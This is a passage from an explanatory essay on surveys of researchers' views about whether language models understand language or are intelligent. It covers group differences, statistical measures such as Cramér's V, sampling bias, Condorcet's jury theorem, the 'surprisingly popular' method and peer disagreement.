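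The gender and regional gaps could overlap if a larger share of the women than of the men lived in Europe, but region is very unlikely to explain the whole gender gap. If men and women answered at the same rate within each region, 61% in the US and 31% in Europe, a 21-point gender gap would require about 77% of the men and only 7% of the women to live in the US.

Living in the US accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (a correlation of 0.22, squared), and believing that recent work is a significant step towards artificial general intelligence accounts for about 18%, so neither predicts an individual's answer well. No background trait had a correlation stronger than 0.25 with any statement in the survey, and Michael and colleagues conclude that opinions vary more within groups than between them.

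The paper doesn't report any difference by seniority, job sector or subfield on the three statements about understanding. None appears in its list of the ten strongest links between background and opinion, but a fairly large difference could be missing from that list, which stops at a correlation of 0.19 and leaves out even the 21-point gender gap on the text-only statement. The paper's one hint about seniority is a minor pattern, accounting for 4% of the variation, in which people with more than 20 publications tended to think that most research in the field is of dubious scientific value.

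### Career stage and verdicts on intelligence

Career stage seemed to matter in the survey by Højer and colleagues. About 77% of senior researchers denied that current systems are intelligent, while about 48% of postdocs and 56% of students called them intelligent.

These shares are hard to reconcile with the overall result, in which only 29% called the systems intelligent. Students and postdocs made up about 45% of respondents in the 2022 survey. With that proportion, the overall figure would have been about 37% if everyone else were as sceptical as the senior researchers.

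The shares fit if students and postdocs made up only about a quarter of the sample. For example, if 23% of 230 people and 52% of another 70 agreed, the total would be 30%. Junior staff, a separate category for which Højer and colleagues give no percentage in the text, could also explain the discrepancy if they were even more sceptical than senior staff. Or the 56% may cover only one of the questionnaire's two student categories, which were research students and bachelor's and master's students. In any of these cases, the figures for students and postdocs could be based on a few dozen people.

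People at different career stages mostly used the same criteria for intelligence but disagreed about whether the systems meet them. Only two of the team's ten criteria showed a significant difference by career stage. Postdocs seldom chose embodiment, and students seldom chose interaction with an environment. The students' answer might explain a little of their greater willingness to call chatbots intelligent, since someone who doesn't require such interaction has one less reason not to. The team found no significant difference between career stages in expectations of future systems.

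### How strong the link is

Højer and colleagues measured the strength of these links with Cramér's V. It is 0 if every group answers in the same proportions, and 1 if the link between group and answer is as strong as it can be. The formula is

V = √(χ² ÷ (n × (k − 1)))

where n is the number of people and k is the number of rows or columns in the table of answers, whichever is smaller. To find χ² (chi-squared), take each cell of the table, square the difference between the actual count and the count expected if all groups had answered alike, divide by the expected count, and add up the results. Here is an invented example:

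| | Intelligent | Not intelligent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 58 | 42 | 100 |
| Senior researchers | 42 | 58 | 100 |

If the career-stage groups had answered alike, each cell would contain 50 people. Every cell differs from that by 8, so χ² is 4 × 8² ÷ 50 = 5.12, and Cramér's V is √(5.12 ÷ 200) = 0.16, which is a weak link. Someone who guessed each person's answer from their career stage would be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

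Højer and colleagues also report a V of 0.16 for career stage, but it may describe a wider gap than the one in the example. If they kept all four answers to their question and compared at least four career stages, then k − 1 is 3 instead of 1, which makes V smaller. With only two groups and two answers, V would be 0.27 if 23% of the 230 people in one group and 52% of the 70 in the other agreed. In the larger table, the same gap could give a V of only about 0.15.

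Chance, by contrast, inflates V, which can't be negative and so usually comes out above zero even when the groups don't really differ. With 300 people, six career stages and four answers, chance alone would produce a V of around 0.13. If career stage made no difference, a link at least as strong as the one reported would turn up about once in 30 tests (p = 0.033), and the team tested dozens of links. Students may well be more willing than senior researchers to call these systems intelligent, but it would take a second survey to be confident of that.

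### Field and research goals

The link with research area was stronger (V = 0.27, p = 0.001). However, respondents chose from 15 areas, and with so many small groups, chance alone would give a V of about 0.22.

Computational linguists were the most sceptical, with about 86% denying that current systems are intelligent. About 73% of people who named AI as their main field also denied it, which was above average. In cognitive science and computational social science, about 45% called the systems intelligent. Human-computer interaction was the only area where a majority did (60%), but it had just eight respondents, and the result would have reversed if two of them had answered differently.

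Field seems to matter among philosophers too. Philosophers of cognitive science were more likely than their colleagues to say that Searle's Chinese room understands. The 2020 poll overrepresented men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology. Correcting for this lowered the share who accepted the idea of conscious future AI, so these groups, taken together, were probably more likely than other philosophers to accept it.

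Respondents' research goals were also associated with their opinions about intelligence. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, the 16% who said they aim to create intelligent technology were more likely than others to call current systems intelligent (V = 0.21). The 22% who document or criticise technology's effects on society were more likely to disagree strongly that current systems are intelligent (V = 0.25). Both groups also differed from other respondents in what they expected of future systems.

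The full wording of the first goal, "Creating technology that qualifies for my notion of 'intelligence'", may have produced part of the link. If two engineers do the same work on language models, one who thinks the models are intelligent could select this goal for that reason, while one who thinks they aren't might not. Their goals would then appear to differ when only their opinions of the models do.

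### Use of generative AI

Dreksler and colleagues tested whether age, gender, religiosity, political views and how often respondents used tools like ChatGPT predicted when they expected AI to have subjective experience. Among AI researchers, only frequency of use did, and more frequent users gave earlier dates.

| How often the researcher used generative AI | Median year by which AI with experience is 50% likely | Researchers |
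|---|---|---|
| Never | 2075 | 2 |
| Once or twice, but not now | 2088 | 27 |
| Every few months | 2055 | 19 |
| About once a month | 2050 | 44 |
| About once a week | 2050 | 93 |
| About once a day | 2048 | 92 |
| More than once a day | 2043 | 151 |

Most of the drop is in the top rows of the table, which cover few people. Nearly nine in ten of all the researchers surveyed used the tools at least monthly, and the group medians among them differ by only seven years. Answers varied much more within each group. Among the heaviest users, the middle half ranged from 2030 to 2066.

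Dreksler and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They ran many tests without correcting for how many they ran, and they warn that a few extreme answers distort the size of the effect in their statistical model. For example, among the 27 researchers who had stopped using the tools, the mean answer was the year 2349, more than 250 years later than the median. The direction of the trend is more trustworthy than its estimated size.

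None of the five traits predicted the public's forecasts, though some were associated with other opinions. Women in the public sample were generally more opposed than men to developing AI with subjective experience. When judging whether an AI system has experience, older people put less weight on philosophers of mind and more on technical AI experts. People further to the right politically put less weight on neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Among researchers, heavier users of generative AI attached more importance to an AI system's reports about its own experience.

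### Possible explanations

Training in linguistics could explain why computational linguists are so sceptical, since they study the structure and meaning that critics say the models lack. It might also explain part of the gender gap in 2022, because women were more likely to think that linguistic structure will be necessary. That belief correlated at 0.19 with being a woman and at −0.38 with agreeing with the text-only statement. If gender mattered only through views on linguistic structure, its correlation with the text-only statement would be about 0.07 in size (0.19 × 0.38). The 21-point gap corresponds to almost 0.19, so these views probably explain less than half of it. Views on linguistic structure are also a poor stand-in for training. Michael and colleagues asked which subfields people had worked in during the previous three years, which doesn't show whether they had studied linguistics.

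Another possibility is that each generation of researchers keeps the outlook of its early career. Someone who has watched earlier methods rise and fall may be slow to call the latest one intelligent, while a student who started after ChatGPT has less to compare it with. A single survey can't distinguish this from the possibility that people grow more sceptical with age, or that enthusiasts are more likely to leave research before they become senior.

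Repeated surveys can help show whether a field's views shifted because people changed their minds or because its members changed. The philosophers' survey ran in 2009 and 2020, so its organisers could compare people who answered twice with the rest of their departments. Belief in a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't depend on experience) became more common in those departments, although the people who answered both times had moved slightly away from it. The growth must have come from other people, probably including younger philosophers who had joined since 2009. No survey has followed researchers' views on language models in this way.

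Exposure to the systems could explain the trend among AI researchers. Regular use might persuade people that the technology is moving quickly, or people who already expect a great deal of it might use it more. The results don't show which came first. The public's forecasts don't show a similar trend, which suggests that using a chatbot isn't enough to make people expect conscious AI sooner, although the public sample had far fewer daily users. Exposure might also help explain the gap between students and senior researchers, if students use chatbots more. Højer and colleagues didn't ask about use, and Dreksler and colleagues didn't include seniority or field in their analysis.

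People may also be inclined to believe what suits their careers. The 2022 survey offers a crude test, because company researchers have the most obvious stake in language models. Job sector clearly affected opinions about companies, with 82% of academics but only 58% of people in industry saying that private firms have too much influence on the field. Michael and colleagues mention no comparable difference for the statements about understanding, which counts somewhat against the idea that employers shape these answers. But academics have careers to protect too. For example, a linguist has a reason to doubt that text alone is enough for understanding if that would make their expertise look less useful.

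A survey may attract different kinds of people from different groups. Michael and colleagues personally invited 568 prolific authors, whereas 37% of all respondents heard about the survey through Twitter. The research groups that Højer and colleagues contacted through their own networks were mostly in language processing, computational social science and human-computer interaction. Computational social science and human-computer interaction are among the fields most willing to call current systems intelligent, so the figures for those two fields may partly reflect whom the team knew. The team also removed gender from its published data to protect respondents' anonymity, so outsiders can't check from the data whether the 2022 gender gap recurs.

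Recruitment is a less likely explanation for the trend with AI use, because Dreksler and colleagues invited researchers at random and didn't reveal the topic. But few of those invited took part, and among AI enthusiasts, daily users may have been quicker to open an email about AI.

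## What a split among experts is evidence for

When a field divides almost evenly over a question, an outsider may conclude that the question is open and that neither answer is much likelier than the other. This is an argument from expert opinion, and it depends on four premises:

1. The people who answered the survey represent the field.
2. People in the field are experts on the question.
3. They reached their opinions independently.
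4. They all answered the same question.
5. So the balance of their answers is evidence about which answer is true.

Michael and colleagues don't make this argument about their 51-to-49 result. They present their findings as a description of what the field thinks, and say that a majority vote can't settle the issues. But anyone who cites the result as a sign that machine understanding is an open question relies on some version of the argument.

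### How well 327 people represent the field

If chance alone had picked the 327 respondents from the 6,323 eligible researchers, the usual formula would give the margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 327) ≈ 5.4 percentage points

If the 327 respondents were a random sample of the field, agreement in the whole field would probably lie between about 46% and 56%. It wouldn't matter much that only a small share of the field answered, since a random sample of 327 gives almost as precise an estimate for a field ten times the size.

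But the respondents chose themselves. Suppose all 327 took a side and 167 of them agreed. If nothing at all is known about the other 5,996 researchers, the limits are:

lowest possible agreement = 167 ÷ 6,323 ≈ 3%

highest possible agreement = (167 + 5,996) ÷ 6,323 ≈ 97%

The true figure is unlikely to be near either limit, because nearly everyone who didn't answer would have to hold the same opinion. But much smaller differences between respondents and non-respondents can still distort the result. Suppose 6.4% of the researchers who agree with the text-only statement answered the survey, but only 4.3% of those who disagree did. If 51% of respondents agreed, only about 41% of the whole field would agree. If the response rates were reversed, about 61% would.

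The two rates may not have been far apart. The instructions described the questionnaire as being about "issues being publicly discussed in NLP", and only three of its 32 statements concerned understanding, so people with strong views on that subject had no special reason to take part. But the instructions also asked people to share the survey widely, and people tend to share things with colleagues they get on with. About three-quarters of respondents used Twitter to follow or discuss the field, and nobody knows how that share compares with the field as a whole.

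US researchers were overrepresented, making up 58% of the sample but 35% of the Association for Computational Linguistics' membership. Reducing their share to 35% lowers overall agreement to about 46%, but that estimate depends heavily on Asia and the Pacific, where few people answered. The overall figure would be about 44% if researchers there agreed as rarely as Europeans did (31%), and about 52%, close to the survey's own result, if they agreed as often as Americans did (61%).

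Michael and colleagues decided against reweighting. They had no direct figures for their target population, only for the association's members, and the two can differ considerably. Students, for example, made up 53% of members and 35% of respondents, but many student members may not have published the two papers the survey required. The team also feared that giving a few Asian respondents more weight would mostly magnify noise, and that those few might be unusual in ways nobody had measured. These are good reasons not to replace the published 51% with 46%, but the calculation still shows that a known imbalance could shift the result by about as much as the sampling error.

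Dreksler and colleagues had a response rate of 6.2%, barely higher than the 2022 survey's. The gap between the lowest and highest possible results equals the share of people who didn't answer, so it was 95 percentage points for the 2022 survey and 94 for theirs. Their survey is still more trustworthy on this point because they invited researchers at random and didn't reveal the topic.

Researchers could still quit the survey once they learned its subject. Of the 582 in the sample, 502 finished, so at most 80 of them dropped out because of the subject. The sample excludes anyone who left before completing the first question, which was already about consciousness, sentience and agency.

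### Who is an expert on understanding?

The text-only statement combines the question of what a model could learn to do from enough text with the question of whether doing it would amount to understanding. These questions call for different knowledge, and at least four groups have a reasonable claim to expertise on one or the other.

People who build language models know how training works and what it has so far failed to teach. They are the obvious people to ask what a larger or better model could do, though the speed of recent progress surprised many of them too. Their expertise helps them much less in deciding what counts as understanding. Two-thirds of the 2022 respondents agreed that most of the research published in their field is of "dubious scientific value", and 82% thought the field should make more use of neighbouring sciences such as cognitive science and sociolinguistics, though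 they expected only 53% of their colleagues to think so. The second answer suggests that many respondents wouldn't claim to be the only experts, although neither question was about machine understanding.

Linguists know how much a listener has to supply to interpret even a simple remark, and they can construct sentences that reveal when a system is relying on superficial patterns. But their theories describe people, and they disagree about what meaning is. A linguist who defines meaning as a relation between words and a speaker's intentions has already largely answered whether text-only models understand language.

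Philosophers have spent decades studying what it takes for words to have meaning. They are practised at noticing when a conclusion follows only from someone's choice of definition, which is a real risk here. But they have no agreed theory of meaning, and few of them know in detail how language models work. Survey results also depend on which philosophers are asked, as the answers about Searle's Chinese room showed.

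Psychologists have experience testing minds that can't explain themselves, such as those of infants and animals. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic until a psychologist showed that it was reacting to small movements by its questioners. BERT's apparent skill with arguments similarly disappeared when researchers removed a verbal clue. But psychological tests were designed for people or animals. Unlike a child, a language model may have read thousands of discussions of a reasoning test before taking it.

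A survey of model builders is good evidence about what models could do and weaker evidence about whether doing it would count as understanding. Dreksler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about subjective experience. They recommend surveying philosophers of mind, neuroscientists and other consciousness specialists, who have theoretical frameworks that AI researchers may lack. They also suggest a separate survey of the researchers who develop the most advanced systems. No survey has put the 2022 statements to all four groups, so it isn't known whether linguists, philosophers or psychologists would split in the same way.

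### Condorcet's jury theorem

Even if each expert is only slightly better than a coin toss, a large number of them can be very reliable together. The French mathematician Condorcet proved this in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each of n voters is right with the same probability p, independently of the rest. If p is more than one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as n grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty. The formula is

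P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

with the sum taken over every k greater than n/2. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n voters are right. The table gives the results when each voter is right 55% of the time.

| Number of voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 327 | 96.5% |

By the same theorem, if each of the 327 voters were right only 45% of the time, the majority would be wrong 96.5% of the time. A large vote is therefore reassuring only if the typical voter is right more than half the time, and nobody can check that when the answer to the question is unknown.

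The figure of 96.5% is also the chance of a correct majority *before* anyone counts the votes. A very close count is much weaker evidence. For someone who starts out undecided, the odds in favour of the winning answer are

odds = (p ÷ (1 − p))^(winning votes − losing votes)

If 158 people agreed with the text-only statement and 152 disagreed, the lead is six votes. If p, each person's chance of being right, is 55%, the odds that the statement is true are about 3.3 to 1. If four of the people who agreed had disagreed instead, the odds would be about 1.5 to 1 that it is false.

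The multimodal statement got 67% agreement, or about 208 votes to 102. From that split, the same formula gives odds of more than a billion to one that a multimodal model could understand language. Nobody should be that confident because of a survey. The formula goes wrong mainly because it treats every vote as a separate piece of evidence.

### Why 327 opinions are not 327 pieces of evidence

People who answer a questionnaire without seeing one another's answers may still not judge independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that votes can have common causes even when no voter influences another. For example, jurors who hear the same lying witness will tend to make the same error. Shared concepts, methods and assumptions have the same effect as shared evidence.

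Most researchers in language processing in 2022 probably knew the same few large models and the same arguments, such as Bender and Koller's octopus. If one of those arguments contains a mistake, everyone it persuaded shares the mistake. Researchers' sources may also differ by region. Michael and colleagues mention research showing that machine-learning researchers in the US and China are surprisingly disconnected in whom they cite, and they suspect that language processing is similar. A survey that reaches few people in China may therefore miss a set of shared influences as well as some individuals.

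An invented example shows how much common causes matter. Suppose that the evidence available to a field points the right way three times in four. When it does, each researcher has a 65% chance of being right. When it is misleading, each has only a 25% chance. Averaged over both cases, each researcher is right 55% of the time, exactly as in the table:

0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 25% = 55%

But the majority of 327 researchers will almost always reach the conclusion the evidence supports, even when that evidence is misleading, so it will be right about 75% of the time instead of 96.5%. Surveying all 6,323 eligible researchers wouldn't help, because they would all have the same misleading evidence.

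Restricting the theorem to cases with the same shared evidence could well make the voters' remaining errors independent, but each voter would then have to be right more than half the time given that evidence. This fails exactly when the evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. More realistic versions of the theorem can still show that larger groups do better than smaller ones, but not that a huge group is bound to be right.

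Discussion also makes opinions less independent. According to Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, some researchers have found that crowds do worse if their members can communicate, presumably because their errors become related. Scientists communicate all the time, at conferences and in one another's papers. They should still do so, since researchers who never talked would miss good arguments and repeat mistakes that others had already found. But it means that a hundred survey respondents who agree may all be relying on the same reason.

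### One percentage from several questions

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that the same answer is correct for every voter. Respondents to the 2022 survey chose their own meaning of "understand", so some may have been answering different questions, as in a verbal dispute.

A split can then appear where there is hardly any disagreement. Suppose that half the respondents take "understand" to mean competent use of language, and 95% of them agree with the text-only statement. The other half think that understanding requires contact with the world, and 7% of them agree. The total is

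0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 7% = 51%

In this example, respondents nearly agree on each of two questions, so the evenly divided total doesn't describe opinion on either. The real answers are probably less neat, because respondents also disagreed about what models could do. But the 51% result is consistent with a similar pattern, so it is weak evidence that any one well-defined question about understanding divides the field evenly.

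### The answer that is more popular than expected

Counting votes can also mislead when a minority knows something the majority doesn't. To address this, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed picking the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people in one of their experiments said yes because they knew that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than the actual vote, which made "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular.

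To see why this should work, imagine that 60% of people would say yes in the real world, where Philadelphia isn't the capital, and that 90% would say yes in a world where it was. People know both figures but don't know which world they live in. Someone who gives probability q to its being the capital will predict

predicted share of "yes" = q × 90% + (1 − q) × 60%

Unless q is zero, the predicted vote for "yes" is above 60%. The actual vote is 60%, which is lower than predicted, so "no" wins. Prelec and colleagues prove that in a large enough group of ideal reasoners, the correct answer always gets a larger share of the vote than the group predicts on average, provided that not everyone votes for it. They also prove that no method based only on people's votes and their confidence can guarantee the right answer, even with ideal reasoners.

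They tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. Art professionals, for example, knew that most works sell for modest sums, so they guessed low when they were unsure. For a work worth $100,000, an average professional had about a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of the panel was right only about 10% of the time. A majority vote counts that common knowledge once for every voter. The method discounts it by comparing votes with predictions.

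In the 2022 survey, the method favours "yes" on the multimodal statement and "no" on the benchmark statement. It also favours "yes" on the text-only statement, but only by 51% to 49%.

That last result changes after correcting for geography. Respondents were asked to predict the answers of all eligible researchers, not just those who took part. If agreement among eligible researchers is really 46%, it is lower than predicted, and "no" becomes the surprisingly popular answer. A similar correction would probably lower the multimodal figure to about 62%, still just above the predicted 60%.

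Guesswork could also explain the multimodal result. If half of the respondents guessed by picking the middle band of predictions (counted as 50%), while the other half correctly picked 60–80% (counted as 70%), the average would be the 60% that the survey found. "Yes" would then be surprisingly popular without anyone having special knowledge. Prelec and colleagues point out that 50:50 guesses push their method towards the majority answer. Their results were weakest for general knowledge, where 81% of the average predictions fell between 40% and 60%. In the 2022 survey, all three predictions about understanding fell in that range.

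The same explanation is less convincing for the benchmark statement. An average of 47% would require about 85% of respondents to pick the middle band and the rest to pick 20–40%. Many respondents probably did overestimate their colleagues' faith in benchmarks. That is a finding about what researchers believe their colleagues think, and it doesn't imply that the benchmarks are bad.

A more basic problem is that the method works only if votes depend on the truth. More people would say that Philadelphia was the capital if it were, because some would have learned it at school or seen it on a map. It is much less clear that more researchers would have agreed with the text-only statement in 2022 if it were true, because no model with unlimited text existed to examine and the arguments would have been much the same either way. Respondents would also need some idea of how their colleagues would vote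 if the statement were true and if it were false, and they had no obvious way to form one.

Prelec and colleagues suggest using their method for legal and historical disputes and judgments of artistic merit, as well as for facts that someone can look up. They also recommend asking what is more likely "given current evidence", because the method can at best find the answer that the available evidence supports. A future survey could ask about a specific ability in those terms, such as whether a text-only model will be able to answer questions about an unfamiliar novel as well as a careful reader. Some researchers might well have relevant results that others haven't seen. But Michael and colleagues note that the method has had more mixed results in tests on predictions than in tests on known facts.

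### Whether to suspend judgment

If the survey doesn't show which answer is right, perhaps the sensible response is to have no opinion. Philosophers have discussed this as a question about "epistemic peers", people equally well informed about a subject and equally good at judging the evidence.

In David Christensen's example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, because at least one of them has made a mistake and neither has any independent reason to think it was the other. On this *conciliatory* view, a researcher who learns that about half of their equally capable colleagues disagree with them about whether text-only models could understand language should move a long way towards 50% confidence.

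Others, such as Thomas Kelly, reply that what people should believe depends on the evidence as well as on who disagrees. If one friend did the sum correctly, that friend has a good reason for saying $43, while the other has only a bad calculation. Similarly, a researcher who has found a real flaw in an argument doesn't have to disregard it because many colleagues haven't noticed it. Critics add that philosophers disagree about the conciliatory view itself, so its supporters seem committed to giving it up.

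The 2022 split is more difficult than the restaurant example. The friends agree on what a share of the bill is, and they can check their answers with a calculator. Two researchers who mean different things by "understand" may not disagree at all, in which case neither has to become less confident. A model builder and a philosopher are also hardly peers in the relevant sense, because each knows things the other doesn't.

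An outsider who hasn't studied the arguments has no conclusion of their own to defend, so they have less reason to resist the conciliatory advice. It is reasonable for them to suspend judgment on the text-only statement, though the survey adds only a little support for doing so because of the weaknesses in its sample and wording. They can still reach conclusions about related questions. For example, a person can be unsure whether a model understands a contract but confident, after testing it, that it can find the cancellation clause.

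To go further, a reader needs the experts' reasons, which a survey of opinions doesn't record. Suppose most of the 49% were relying on Bender and Koller's argument that text supplies only form. The number of people who accept that argument doesn't affect whether it is sound, so if it has a fatal flaw, its popularity is no reason to keep believing it. The same is true of whatever persuaded the 51%.
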